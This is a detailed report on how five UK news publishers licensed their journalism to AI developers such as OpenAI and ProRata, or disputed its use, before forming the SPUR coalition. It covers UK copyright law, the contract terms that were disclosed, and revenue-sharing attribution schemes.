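# AI licensing deals and disputes of the BBC, Sky News, Financial Times, Guardian and Telegraph before they founded SPUR

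## The five publishers and what AI companies want from them

The BBC, Sky News, the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Telegraph launched SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a coalition of news publishers, on 26 February 2026. It aims to set shared standards for how AI developers use journalism. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Cohere, build AI models or products that answer questions. According to *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026), the five publishers had started talking because AI companies were scraping their sites (copying articles automatically and in bulk) without a licence. The heads of the five wrote in an open letter that their reporting and archives had become "foundational training material for AI systems".

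Until then each publisher had dealt with AI developers on its own. The Financial Times and the Guardian had signed several licences, and Sky News had joined a revenue-sharing scheme. The BBC and the Telegraph had no reported licences. The BBC had threatened one developer with legal action, and the Guardian was suing another. The five compete for the same readers but don't all earn their money in the same way, which probably partly explains why they made such different choices.

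### How each of the five earns its money

The BBC is a public corporation with no shareholders, and its current Royal Charter runs until December 2027. Its main income is the licence fee, which British households must pay if they watch live television or use BBC iPlayer. Its news site is free to read in Britain, so the BBC loses no sale when somebody reads its reporting inside a chatbot. But it does lose contact with a person who pays for it, at a time when it has to persuade the government and the public that the fee is worth paying. In *United Kingdom* (2025), an overview of the country's news industry from Oxford University's Reuters Institute, Jim Egan describes more redundancies at BBC News and a debate over what might replace the fee.

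Sky News belongs to Sky, a pay-television company owned by the American group Comcast. Its website is free and carries advertising, and the channel has long depended on money from its parent company. When Comcast bought Sky in 2018, it promised to keep funding Sky News for ten years, and that period is nearing its end. In January 2025 Sky News announced a strategic review, aiming to raise some money directly from its audience. Egan leaves open whether an established broadcaster can earn much that way.

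The Financial Times and the Telegraph rely mainly on subscriptions and keep most of their articles behind a paywall. Nikkei, a Japanese media group, has owned the Financial Times since 2015. The Telegraph was up for sale because its owner, RedBird IMI, a fund in which Abu Dhabi's International Media Investments holds 75%, had decided to sell it over concern about a foreign state's role in British media. In June 2025 the Reuters Institute expected a consortium led by the American firm RedBird Capital to take over. That bid collapsed in November 2025, and the Daily Mail's owner, DMGT, agreed to buy the paper instead. The sale was still incomplete when SPUR began. An owner about to sell may well prefer not to bind the buyer to long contracts, but it is speculation that this influenced the Telegraph.

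The Guardian is published by Guardian Media Group, which the Scott Trust owns. It keeps its website open to everyone, asks readers to contribute and sells advertising. Because the site is open, it is easy to copy with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content. The Guardian also has a lot to lose from AI answers that make visiting its site unnecessary, since every visit is a chance to ask for a contribution.

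None of the five publishers is in a comfortable position. Only 10% of people in the UK pay for online news, according to the Reuters Institute. Over twelve years, the share who get news from television fell from 79% to 48%, and the share who get it from print fell from 59% to 12%, so the business has moved to the web, where AI products also operate. But the publishers have reputations that are useful to AI developers whose products sometimes get facts wrong. The BBC and the Financial Times are among the most trusted news brands in the UK, where only 35% of people trust the news overall.

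### One article, three uses

An AI developer might want a paywalled Financial Times article for training, grounding or display. A contract can treat each of these uses separately.

Training means using text to set a model's internal parameters before it goes into use. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the steps. The developer gathers billions of items, many of them from the open web, and removes duplicates and poor-quality text. It breaks the rest into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents these as numbers. The model then receives the start of a sentence, such as "The chain will close forty", and has to predict the next word. The training process adjusts the parameters to make the right word more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One article changes the parameters very little, so a developer that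 pays for training text is paying for an archive, with decades of edited prose on many subjects. The finished model has no collection of articles to consult, although models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text.

Grounding happens after training, when a user asks a question such as "Is my local supermarket closing?" The product searches an index of web pages or a publisher's feed, fetches the article, and passes its text to the model with the question. The model then bases its answer on that text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It keeps answers up to date and reduces invented facts, and most AI search products rely on it. A single article matters a great deal for grounding, above all on the day it appears, because a model that finished training months ago has no information about the closures.

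Display rights are permission to show users summaries, quotations or extracts. The product might show a four-sentence summary, a quotation from the chief executive and a link to the Financial Times. Display is separate from grounding, which concerns the text that goes into the model. A contract could let a developer use the article to check an answer but forbid showing any of it to users.

Display can replace a visit to the publisher's site when grounding supplies it with fresh material. A reader who only wanted to know whether their own town was on the list can get the answer without opening the article, and the Financial Times loses a chance to sell a subscription. With a Guardian story, the publisher would lose a chance to ask for a contribution and show some advertising. Training by itself is a poor substitute for this week's news, though it can replace a visit to older, more settled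 material, such as an explainer on how company insolvency works. Links can also bring in readers who would never have opened the paper, so the overall effect of display on a publisher depends on how many people click.

Copyright only partly covers this problem. The UK Government explains, using a news article as its example, that copyright protects the journalist's choice of words but leaves others free to repeat the facts. An AI summary that gives the forty towns in new wording may therefore take little that the law protects and still leave readers no reason to visit the article. However, the developer had to copy the article to produce the summary, and copying generally needs permission.

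### Copyright law when SPUR began, and since

Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who wants to copy an article needs the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies. Some exceptions cover quotation, news reporting and certain temporary copies. The Intellectual Property Office's official guidance, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), also lists text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. That exception covers only non-commercial research, so it is of little help to a company developing a commercial product.

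In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on changing this. It offered four options:

- leave the law alone
- require a licence in all cases
- create a broad exception for data mining
- create an exception from which rights holders could opt out, with rules on transparency

Ministers preferred the opt-out, which would have let AI companies train on a publisher's work unless the publisher refused in a form that crawlers could read. Under existing law, the companies need permission first. A publisher that didn't opt out would have had no training rights left to sell.

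The Guardian, the Financial Times and the Telegraph belonged to the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, a group of media and arts organisations that rejected the government's plan in December 2024. The heads of the BBC and Sky criticised it in June 2025. The consultation, which closed in February 2025, received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the government's preferred option. Many of them sent template letters written by campaigners, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. People in the creative industries feared that AI developers would use their work without payment to compete with them, and thought an opt-out impractical. Some AI companies and researchers disliked the plan because they said other countries were more permissive.

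Parliament then required ministers, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, to publish a full report and an economic assessment. Ministers promised the report by 18 March 2026 in the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement from that December. When the five publishers launched SPUR, three weeks before that deadline, the law was the same as before the consultation and ministers had not formally dropped the opt-out.

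It came out on 18 March. The government abandoned the opt-out without replacing it, saying that it "no longer has a preferred option" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026). Ministers promised to gather more evidence and proposed not to intervene in the licensing market for now. This reduced the threat to the five publishers' right to refuse, but gave them no new way to find out who had copied their articles or to make anyone pay.

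Even a strict British rule would have limited reach, because the law of the country where copying takes place normally applies. Much training takes place in the United States, where developers rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. The UK Government counted more than 70 reported American copyright cases over AI, most of them about fair use, and regarded it as unsettled whether the defence covers training. In the main British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its central claim during the trial after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. The High Court dismissed Getty's remaining copyright argument because it found that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the case did not settle whether unlicensed training in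 Britain is lawful.

Copyright law has not changed since. In a statement to the UK Parliament on the March report, a minister promised a review of the tools creators have for controlling their work online, along with work on AI labels and on digital imitations of real people. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* notes that a later reply to a Lords committee largely covered the same ground. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. On 27 August 2026, the government replied that it was considering the idea as part of its review and would not change copyright law until it was confident the changes would work.

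In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (13 October 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture and media committee, asked which minister was now responsible for the issue after a reorganisation of departments. She noted that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take, and asked when it would publish the promised review. The courts may act before the government does. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but a ruling will leave some of the British questions open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates.

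### Licences and disputes up to 26 February 2026

Contracts between publishers and AI developers are confidential, so the table below shows only what the parties announced or journalists reported. It may leave out undisclosed agreements, and the gap could be large. A March 2026 study by the Publishers Association, the trade body for book and journal publishers, put the true value of AI licensing in its field at "many multiples of public estimates", according to Lewis Silkin.

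The table also leaves out older distribution agreements. FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, keeps a list of publishers' agreements with technology companies that separates AI agreements from those for Google News Showcase and Apple News. Google News Showcase, which began in 2020, pays publishers to appear in a section of Google News. The Financial Times, the Guardian and the Telegraph have all taken part. Apple News is an app that carries articles from the BBC, Sky News, the Guardian and the Telegraph. The Telegraph has therefore done business with both Google and Apple, although it has no reported AI licence.

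Of the companies in the table, ProRata is an American start-up that shares revenue from AI answers with the publishers whose work it uses. Perplexity runs a search engine that gives its results as written answers. Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells AI models to businesses.

| Publisher | Other party | Licence or dispute | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Apple | Complaint over false AI-written news alerts | December 2024 |
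| BBC | Perplexity | Threat of legal action over copying | June 2025 |
| Sky News | ProRata | Licence with a share of revenue | November 2024 |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | Licence | 29 April 2024 |
| Financial Times | ProRata | Licence with a share of revenue | August 2024 |
| Financial Times | Microsoft | Content partnership for Copilot Daily, a spoken news summary | October 2024 |
| Financial Times | Google | Payment for AI display rights | Reported 26 February 2026 |
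| Guardian | Microsoft | Complaint over an AI-written poll beside a Guardian article | October 2023 |
| Guardian | ProRata | Licence with a share of revenue | November 2024 |
| Guardian | Cohere | Lawsuit in the United States, with other publishers | February 2025 |
| Guardian | OpenAI | Licence | 14 February 2025 |
| Guardian | Google | Payment for AI display rights | December 2025 |
| Telegraph | None | No reported licence or dispute | – |

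## The Financial Times and Guardian licences with OpenAI

On 29 April 2024 the Financial Times became the first large British news publisher to announce a licence with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The Guardian announced its own on 14 February 2025. The terms are confidential, and outsiders know about them only from press releases, which both sides used to promote the deals, and from a few answers OpenAI gave to reporters. Both licences let ChatGPT show summaries of the publisher's articles with credit and links. The Financial Times also let OpenAI train its models on its archive. It is unclear whether the Guardian did the same.

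### What the Financial Times gave and got

Under the agreement, ChatGPT users see "select attributed summaries, quotes and rich links" when a question calls for them, according to the Financial Times statement reproduced in OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). A rich link presumably takes the reader straight to the article, but both companies declined to describe one to Nieman Lab, Harvard's journalism publication, for *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024). The word "select" also doesn't specify how often ChatGPT must use the Financial Times, or whether there is a minimum. The licence covers grounding as well as display, since ChatGPT can draw on new articles as the newspaper publishes them.

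The two companies were vaguer about training. They said the deal would help improve the "usefulness" of OpenAI's models "by incorporating FT journalism", which could mean training or just giving ChatGPT better articles to consult. An OpenAI spokesperson, Kayla Wood, confirmed to Nieman Lab that the licence includes the archive, even articles behind the standard and premium paywalls, and allows OpenAI to train on it. Tobitt (2024), in *FT becomes first UK newsbrand to announce licensing deal with OpenAI*, likewise reported that the deal covered current articles and archive data for training. The deal doesn't extend to the other titles of Nikkei, the FT's owner.

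A crawler without a subscription gets little of the Financial Times's paywalled text, so the newspaper was selling OpenAI something that would have been hard, though not impossible, to collect from the open web. *How the Financial Times is putting audience at the heart* (Tinworth, 2026) contains live notes from a September 2026 conference talk by Jon Slade, the newspaper's chief executive. Slade said the newspaper's tools had once counted 1.23 million access requests from a single trial account in eight hours, which he called theft.

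Slade also said that the Financial Times's AI licences let it cut off its live feed if an AI company misuses the articles or leaves out the credit. Slade was talking about the licences in general, so the OpenAI contract probably, but not certainly, has such a clause. Cutting off the feed would be a serious sanction against bad grounding or display, which depend on fresh articles. It would be much less effective against misuse of the archive in training, because withholding new articles doesn't change the parameters of a model that has already learned from the archive.

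In return, OpenAI paid the Financial Times and gave it insight into how ChatGPT uses news, which John Ridding, the newspaper's chief executive at the time, described as being "inside the development loop". The two companies also agreed to develop new AI products and features for the newspaper's readers. Earlier in 2024, the Financial Times had separately bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations, for all its employees.

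### What the Guardian gave and got

The length of the summaries ChatGPT shows affects how many people still need to visit the Guardian's website, and OpenAI and the Guardian describe it differently. OpenAI (2025) said ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users would get "extended summaries" of the Guardian's reporting. The Guardian's statement, as the trade publication Press Gazette printed it, refers to "attributed short summaries and article extracts". Neither side gave a word limit. By contrast, when the business publisher Informa made a deal with Microsoft in May 2024, it announced that the terms restricted how much text could appear word for word.

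ChatGPT can use the Guardian's reporting and archive as a news source. None of this text is paywalled, because the Guardian's site is open. ChatGPT is supposed to credit the Guardian and link to it.

OpenAI did not mention a fee in its announcement, but Press Gazette reported that the Guardian would receive compensation. The Guardian also said that, as part of the partnership, it would roll out ChatGPT Enterprise across the business and use it to develop products and tools for its readers and its own operations. The Financial Times, by contrast, was already a paying customer and agreed to develop products with OpenAI. Whether the Guardian gets the software free, at a discount or at full price is unknown. If it is free or discounted, the software is part of the payment, and the cash is worth less than the whole deal.

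### Did the Guardian license training?

Neither the Guardian nor OpenAI mentioned training when they announced their deal in February 2025. The Guardian may have refused to allow it. However, OpenAI's deals with the Washington Post and the Nordic publisher Schibsted, from the same few months, were also announced in terms of summaries and links, with no mention of training. The Guardian signed just as the market was moving towards grounding. Rob Kelly, who keeps a spreadsheet of these agreements, gives his count in an interview with The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The vast majority of the deals announced in 2024 included training, while by September 2026 it was the emphasis in only 40 to 50 percent.

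But a publisher that has ruled out training has a good reason to say so. Le Monde said so when it licensed its articles to Perplexity in May 2025. The Guardian had more reason than most to do so, because it belonged to a coalition then fighting the British government's opt-out plan. The Financial Times deal also shows the risk of reading too much into a press release, since the meaning of "incorporating FT journalism" became clear only after a reporter asked about it.

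OpenAI may have seen no need to buy training rights from the Guardian, whose articles anyone can read, because it argues that training on publicly available data is fair use. A company with this view has little reason to pay for permission to train on an open website, though it might pay for a paywalled archive. If that was OpenAI's reasoning, the absence of a training clause does not protect the Guardian. OpenAI could have trained on its articles before the deal and could continue to, unless the contract forbids it. The announcement shows only that the two sides didn't have a training licence or didn't want to advertise one.

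### Credit, links and readers

On the day of the Guardian's announcement, Press Gazette asked ChatGPT to summarise the day's news from the Guardian and got 260 words in bullet points, with no link to the newspaper. It then asked about a copyright dispute over James Bond, which the Guardian had reported as an exclusive, and got a 140-word summary with a small link at the bottom.

Two requests are a very small test, and OpenAI may not yet have changed ChatGPT, so the missing link doesn't show a breach of the contract. The results are more useful for showing the Guardian's situation, in which ChatGPT was already summarising its journalism at a length that would satisfy many readers. If ChatGPT was going to do this anyway, a licence at least brought the Guardian a fee and a promise of credit.

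The evidence since then is thin, and most of it comes from the publishers. Keith Underwood, the Guardian's finance chief, made the case for signing in an interview with Tobitt (*Guardian financial chief*, 2025). He said the deals had to respect the Guardian's intellectual property, reach new audiences, and bring credit and "traffic back to our core sites". He did not say how many visits came from ChatGPT. A year later, Slade still listed missing credit among the reasons the Financial Times might cut off a feed.

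Ridding had signed for a more defensive reason. A month before the deal, he told Nieman Lab that AI developers, if they got their way, would undermine the news they trained their models on, and that paying and citing publishers was a better path. *Media Operator*'s "Key questions around OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers" quotes him as rejecting the idea of "pulling up the drawbridge", because good journalism is of little use to a publisher that AI products have cut off from its readers.

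The president of The Economist drew the opposite conclusion in September 2025 and made no AI deals, arguing that products like ChatGPT compete with publishers. Both positions make sense, because a licence is a better deal for a publisher whose articles would be summarised by ChatGPT anyway than for one that can keep its articles out of ChatGPT.

Kelly thinks publishers are wrong to compare visits from AI products with what Google used to send them, and told The Media Copilot that a start-up would be thrilled with the same number of visits. That is true, but a start-up doesn't have an existing newsroom to pay for.

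### What the licences may be worth

Neither publisher has disclosed its fee. Press Gazette, which keeps a running list of AI deals and lawsuits, notes reports from 2024 that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1m and $5m a year to train on their work. Some publishers got far more. The table's figures come from that list, except Axel Springer's, which Nieman Lab took from Bloomberg.

| Publisher | AI developer | Reported price | Date of deal |
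|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | Tens of millions of euros over three years | December 2023 |
| Informa | Microsoft | More than $10m at the start, then three annual payments | May 2024 |
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250m over five years | May 2024 |
| Future | OpenAI | "Not financially material" | December 2024 |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20m to $25m a year | May 2025 |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50m a year | 2026 |

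It is hard to estimate a price for the Financial Times or Guardian licence from these prices. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) covers the Wall Street Journal, The Times, The Sun and several Australian papers, so the $50m or so a year pays for content from many newsrooms. Informa sold academic material. Future publishes specialist magazines and websites, and its phrase means only that the money was too small to affect the company's results much.

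The Financial Times could sell training rights and a paywalled archive, which should have raised its fee. But it signed three weeks before News Corp, when Axel Springer's deal was the main comparison available. The Guardian could cite News Corp's figure in its negotiations, but its website was open and it may not have sold training rights. These facts could support a fee estimate near the bottom of OpenAI's reported range or well above the top.

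Even a fee within that range could matter. Kelly, who used to run a content licensing business, describes the income as close to pure profit because the publisher has already paid for the journalism. A fee of $5m a year, or about £4m, would be less than 1% of the Financial Times Group's 2024 revenue of £540m, but more than 9% of its £42.2m operating profit. It would have covered a sixth of the Guardian's loss of about £24m in the year to March 2025.

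The publishers' results don't show how much they earn from AI licensing. *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to £540m for 2024* (Tobitt, 2025) describes an internal report that breaks the group's income down into advertising, individual subscriptions, specialist titles, corporate services, events and consulting. The breakdown, as Tobitt gives it, has no line for AI licensing. The money could be inside one of the larger categories, such as corporate services. In 2025 revenue rose to £566m and operating profit to £51.8m, according to *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025* (Tobitt, 2026). Advertising had its best year since 2012, so a large AI payment isn't needed to explain the growth.

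The Guardian's revenue figures give only a rough indication of what OpenAI pays it. Ponsford (2026), in *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*, reports that total revenue rose by £6m in the year to March 2026, the first full year of the licence. Most of the growth came from paying online readers, who brought in about £19m more, while the sale of The Observer removed about £18m of print revenue. Revenue from all other sources, including advertising, the remaining print business, Google and OpenAI, must therefore have grown by about £5m in total. This is consistent with an OpenAI fee of a few million pounds, but also with a smaller fee, or a larger one offset by a fall in print revenue.

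### How OpenAI chose its partners

OpenAI seems to have wanted one large publisher per country in its early European deals. It signed Axel Springer in Germany in December 2023, Le Monde in France and Prisa in Spain in March 2024, and the Financial Times in Britain in April. It may have hoped to get good answers in each language and some goodwill with each government without paying every newspaper.

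If that was the plan, it didn't last long in Britain. News Corp signed a deal covering The Times and The Sun less than a month after the Financial Times signed, and Future and the Guardian followed within a year. OpenAI never applied the plan in the United States, where it signed the Associated Press, The Atlantic, Vox Media, Time and several others. Its deal with Schibsted, which OpenAI (2025) announced four days before the Guardian's, covers leading newspapers in Norway and Sweden. France fits the pattern better, as Le Monde was the only French national newspaper on OpenAI's list until OpenAI announced a partnership with Le Figaro on 18 November 2026, more than two and a half years after Le Monde's deal.

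The Decoder, a news site about AI, pointed out in a comment on the early deals that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it chose publishers. A publisher without an offer can't tell whether it asked for too much, came too late or was never considered. The Decoder expected that fear of exclusion would push publishers into bad contracts, and that OpenAI could keep lowering the prices it offered because it had more than enough text.

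How well this argument works depends on whether the articles are used for training or grounding. For training, one more newspaper archive adds little to a model that has already learned from several. For grounding, if the Financial Times, The Times and the Guardian all report that a supermarket chain is closing forty shops, ChatGPT can answer questions about it without the Telegraph's version. Only one newspaper has an exclusive for the first few hours, but rivals soon repeat the main facts, and ChatGPT can use their reports. So each licence that OpenAI signs in Britain probably makes the next one a little less valuable to it, and a publisher that holds out for a better price is taking a risk.

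OpenAI had no deals with publishers in some other countries. Indian publishers complained to a court in New Delhi in January 2025 that OpenAI had made deals abroad but none in India. Danish publishers had negotiated collectively but received no offer from OpenAI. On 27 February 2026, the day after SPUR's launch, the body that represents them announced that it was taking OpenAI to court. It said that OpenAI had declined to negotiate seriously and had then refused to talk to a mediator appointed by the Danish government.

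### Renewals and other licences

OpenAI was still renewing contracts with British publishers at the end of 2026. *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026) is dated 3 December, almost exactly two years after Future's original deal. Kerr (2026), in *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*, adds that Future will give its whole organisation ChatGPT Enterprise and was cutting jobs at the time.

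Neither the Financial Times nor the Guardian has said how long its licence runs, and Press Gazette's list showed no renewal for either as of May 2026. If the Financial Times agreed to three years, as Axel Springer did, its licence would expire in April 2027.

Before SPUR, the Financial Times also had an AI licence with Microsoft, besides those with OpenAI, ProRata and Google. On 1 October 2024, Microsoft named it as a partner for Copilot Daily, a spoken news summary that Microsoft said would use only authorised sources. The Financial Times already supplied articles to Microsoft's news site, MSN, but Press Gazette understood the Copilot agreement to be new. A spoken summary is purely a display use, and listeners are less likely than readers to follow a link. Microsoft didn't disclose what it pays.

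No such extra licence is publicly known for the Guardian. But when it joined the lawsuit against Cohere, the day before the OpenAI announcement, its chief executive, Anna Bateson, said it had "signed agreements with numerous partners". The only AI licence it had made public by then was with ProRata. Bateson may have been counting OpenAI and some older technology contracts, or the Guardian may have had partners it never named.

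## Revenue sharing through ProRata: Sky News, the Guardian and the Financial Times

ProRata gives publishers half the revenue from its AI answers and pays them nothing in advance. A publisher therefore earns money only if people use the product and the answers draw on that publisher's articles. The Financial Times, the Guardian and Sky News joined in 2024. This was Sky News's only known AI content deal before it co-founded SPUR.

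ProRata's founder, Bill Gross, made his name in 1998 with GoTo.com, a search engine that charged advertisers only when somebody clicked on their links. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *A Cash Infusion from Chatbots?* (2025), he had the idea for the company when the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. He doubted that small creators could win by suing, and filed for a patent eight days later.

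### How ProRata divides the money

Publishers let ProRata use their articles for grounding, in which a language model writes answers from them. Annelies Jansen, ProRata's chief business officer, told Tobitt (2025), in *Prorata*, that the agreements cover only this kind of output, not training. An executive at Mansueto Ventures, a publisher that had signed up, said the same in Digiday's *Boston Globe, Future, Vox Media join ProRata's generative AI licensing model*. CJR wrote that publishers had let the company train its model on their archives, but given these two accounts, it was probably using "train" loosely.

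Gross explained the next step to Gelfand in *How Bill Gross is Ensuring Creators Get Their Fair Share*. A language model splits the finished answer into separate claims, looks for each claim in the source articles, and calculates what percentage of the answer came from each publisher. The percentages also depend on how novel each claim is and who reported it first. Readers see them in a bar beside the answer. At the end of each month, ProRata keeps half of its revenue and divides the other half among the publishers according to their contributions.

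Suppose a month's answers earn $10,000 from advertising. ProRata keeps half and sets aside the other half for publishers. A publisher credited with 20% of the content of those answers receives $1,000. If half as many people use the product and advertising falls in proportion, the payment drops to $500. If the number of users stays the same but the attribution method credits the publisher with 15%, the publisher receives $750.

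One publisher's share of the total is likely to be far below 20%. Gross gave Gelfand an example monthly statement in which a publisher contributes to 7,422 of 42,150,000 answers and supplies an average of 23% of each. If every answer counts equally, this publisher supplied about 0.004% of the month's material and would get roughly $40 of every $1m set aside.

### Checking the attribution

ProRata calls its scoring method proprietary. Publishers can see the percentages, and Jansen promised them a portal showing where ProRata uses their work, but they can't recalculate a payment from this information. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) cite Gist, ProRata's search engine, among the AI search products that promise to pay publishers. They describe the compensation rules as "opaque" and see no clear evidence that payment depends on how relevant a source was to the answer.

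Their own method shows how the calculation could be more open. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each participant the average amount it adds across every order in which the participants could join. A language model breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. Suppose a Financial Times article fully supports a point, scoring 1, and a Guardian article supports most of it, scoring 0.6. The two share the first 0.6 equally and the Financial Times takes the remaining 0.4, so the Financial Times gets 0.7 and the Guardian 0.3. Anyone who has the scores can check this arithmetic, but the scores depend on a language model's judgement.

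Revenue is harder to divide when many publishers report the same fact. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues tested several payment rules on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran. On average, 22 publishers had reported each news fact cited in the answers. Dividing the money equally among them gave 42% of the total to established outlets with large newsgathering operations. Paying only the first to publish gave those outlets between 46% and 50%.

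For a single exclusive, the difference is much larger. If the Financial Times breaks the story of the supermarket closures and twenty rivals repeat it, an equal split gives the Financial Times less than 5% of the payment for that fact, while a first-publication rule gives it all of the payment. ProRata's method falls somewhere between the two because it considers who published first, but outsiders don't know how much weight it gives this.

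Identifying who reported something first also requires a record of every publisher's coverage. When Mobius and colleagues compared only the articles retrieved for each question, 86% of the cited facts and comments seemed to have a single source, and the choice of rule made almost no difference. ProRata's library includes only publishers that have signed up, so if the BBC broke a story and Sky News followed it, ProRata could treat Sky News as the original source.

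### Who joined, and whether Sky News invested

The Financial Times was one of the first partners when ProRata launched on 6 August 2024, along with Axel Springer, The Atlantic, Fortune and Universal Music Group. It already had an OpenAI licence, and Axios' *AI startup raises $25M, inks deals with major media companies* (2024) noted that such deals weren't exclusive. In Idealab Studio's *ProRata Invents Generative AI Attribution Technology to Compensate and Credit Content Owners* (2024), John Ridding said there was an "urgent need" to align the incentives of AI platforms and publishers.

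Sky News and the Guardian followed on 20 November 2024, along with Mirror publisher Reach and the European group Mediahuis. ProRata did not list the Telegraph, although Thomas's Financial Times article, *ProRata, which plans to debut an AI search engine in December*, had named it among the groups signing.

The Daily Mail's publisher, DMG Media, went further and bought a stake in ProRata. The Financial Times reported that the investment valued ProRata at about $130m, when the company had no public product. Maher (2024) reported in *DMG Media invests in news publisher-compensating generative AI start-up Prorata* that Sky News was also considering an investment.

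Sky News probably didn't invest in ProRata. ProRata's list of investors that day included DMG Media but not Sky, and so did the list it published in September 2025, after raising another $40m. ProRata didn't say either list was complete, so Sky could have had a small holding, but a company trying to win over publishers would have had good reason to mention it.

### What Sky News wanted from AI companies

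David Rhodes, the executive chairman of Sky News, gave only general reasons for joining and didn't say what Sky News expected to earn. He said ProRata would help advance "high-quality, impartial journalism across AI platforms and publishers", and that Sky News was working with all its partners to secure its investment in reporting.

Rhodes was more specific at a Wall Street Journal conference in London on 11 June 2025, reported in The Hollywood Reporter's *Sky News' David Rhodes, Dow Jones CEO Talk AI "Thugs"* (2025). He wanted "good terms of trade" for how Sky News's reporting appears in AI answers, and warned the media not to repeat its mistakes with the early web and social media. He also thought discussions of AI focused too much on text. Sky News wanted to be a "design partner" to AI companies for when "these models come for video".

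This position was more conciliatory than that of Almar Latour, the chief executive of Dow Jones, who on the same panel called AI companies thugs if they refuse commercial arrangements. Six days later, at an event described in the Reuters Institute's *AI could lead to fewer and better told stories*, Rhodes said AI might also help identify audiences willing to pay for good journalism. Sky News was already looking for such audiences after the strategic review it had announced in January.

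ProRata was an odd match for these plans because its product still worked only with text in July 2025, while Sky News (2025) said it aimed to become a "premium, video-first newsroom". The agreement gave Sky News a share of revenue from written answers and some experience of licensing, but it did not settle how its video would be licensed.

### From a search engine to a box on publishers' websites

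ProRata originally planned to sell subscriptions to its own AI search chatbot and share the income. It launched the chatbot, Gist.ai, in December 2024, but few people used it. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the site had about 36,000 visits in April 2025, according to Digiday. Gross said it had 100,000 visitors in May, which would still be far fewer than ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users.

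Gross called the site a proof of concept and said the real growth would come from publishers' own websites. The company also turned from subscriptions to advertising, which Jansen described to Tobitt as "what publishers really understand". In September 2025 it launched Gist Answers, a search box that publishers can add to their pages. A reader of one newspaper can type a question and get an answer that draws on several others, with an advertisement alongside. The publishers whose work is used in the answer share half the advertising revenue, and the newspaper hosting the box can earn more for displaying or selling the advertisement.

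This means a newspaper's own website may help a rival make money. According to Digiday, publishers can avoid this by limiting the box to their own articles. Jansen argues for including other publishers' articles, saying that one publisher often can't answer a reader's whole question and that a dissatisfied reader will go to ChatGPT instead.

Jansen told the Reuters Institute that by May 2026 ProRata had over 200 partners with almost 1,500 publications, and that more than 150 titles had added the search box. So about nine in ten publications were supplying articles without using the box. In June, ProRata, which now calls its platform Gist, announced that DMGT and four other publishers, none of them founders of SPUR, were adopting its products (Gist, 2026).

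A month later, Gist was describing itself as a platform for tracking and improving brands' visibility in AI answers. This service is for advertisers, which suggests that ProRata doesn't expect its half of the revenue from publishers' search boxes to be enough to sustain the business.

### What publishers may have earned

Gross told Digiday that payments would begin at the end of June 2025, but wouldn't say how much advertising revenue there was to share. Neither ProRata nor the three British publishers have announced a figure since.

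In *Are AI Platforms' Rev Shares a Good Move for Publishers?*, Donnelly estimated ProRata's revenue if it had one million users, with 94,000 paying $20 a month and the rest each bringing in $0.39 a month from advertising, the rate at the music service Spotify. ProRata would make about $2.2m a month, half of it for publishers. But most of this would come from a subscription option that ProRata then put aside. With advertising alone, a million users would bring in $390,000 a month at Spotify's rate. The publishers' half would be $195,000, or less than $1,000 for each of 200 partners.

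A large newspaper would get more than the average. Advertisers may pay more to appear beside a specific question than between songs, and ProRata says its ads earn more per click than ordinary ones. But even a publisher that received ten times the average would make less than $120,000 a year. That is far below the bottom of OpenAI's reported range, and Donnelly puts OpenAI's payments to the American magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at about $16m a year.

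### Why publishers joined, and why it wasn't enough

Publishers had little to lose by joining ProRata. It offered them all the same terms, so they didn't have much to negotiate, and they could still sell licences to others. ProRata credited publishers in every answer and used only licensed articles, which mattered to companies that accused other AI developers of taking their work. An executive at the trade magazine Adweek, which also joined, told Donnelly that signing up was a "no-regret move".

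They also hoped that ProRata would change how larger companies paid. Gross planned to license the attribution technology to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and half the revenue from ChatGPT's answers would be worth much more than half the revenue from Gist's. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic and a member of ProRata's board, told CJR that he liked this solution best, ahead of the kind of licence his magazine had signed with OpenAI.

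But the largest developers had no obvious reason to agree. OpenAI could go on paying fees to the few publishers it chose. Gross thought that if enough publishers blocked AI crawlers at once, they might force developers to agree. CJR doubted this because many publishers had already made their own deals and some crawlers ignore requests to stay away. No large developer is publicly known to have adopted ProRata's system.

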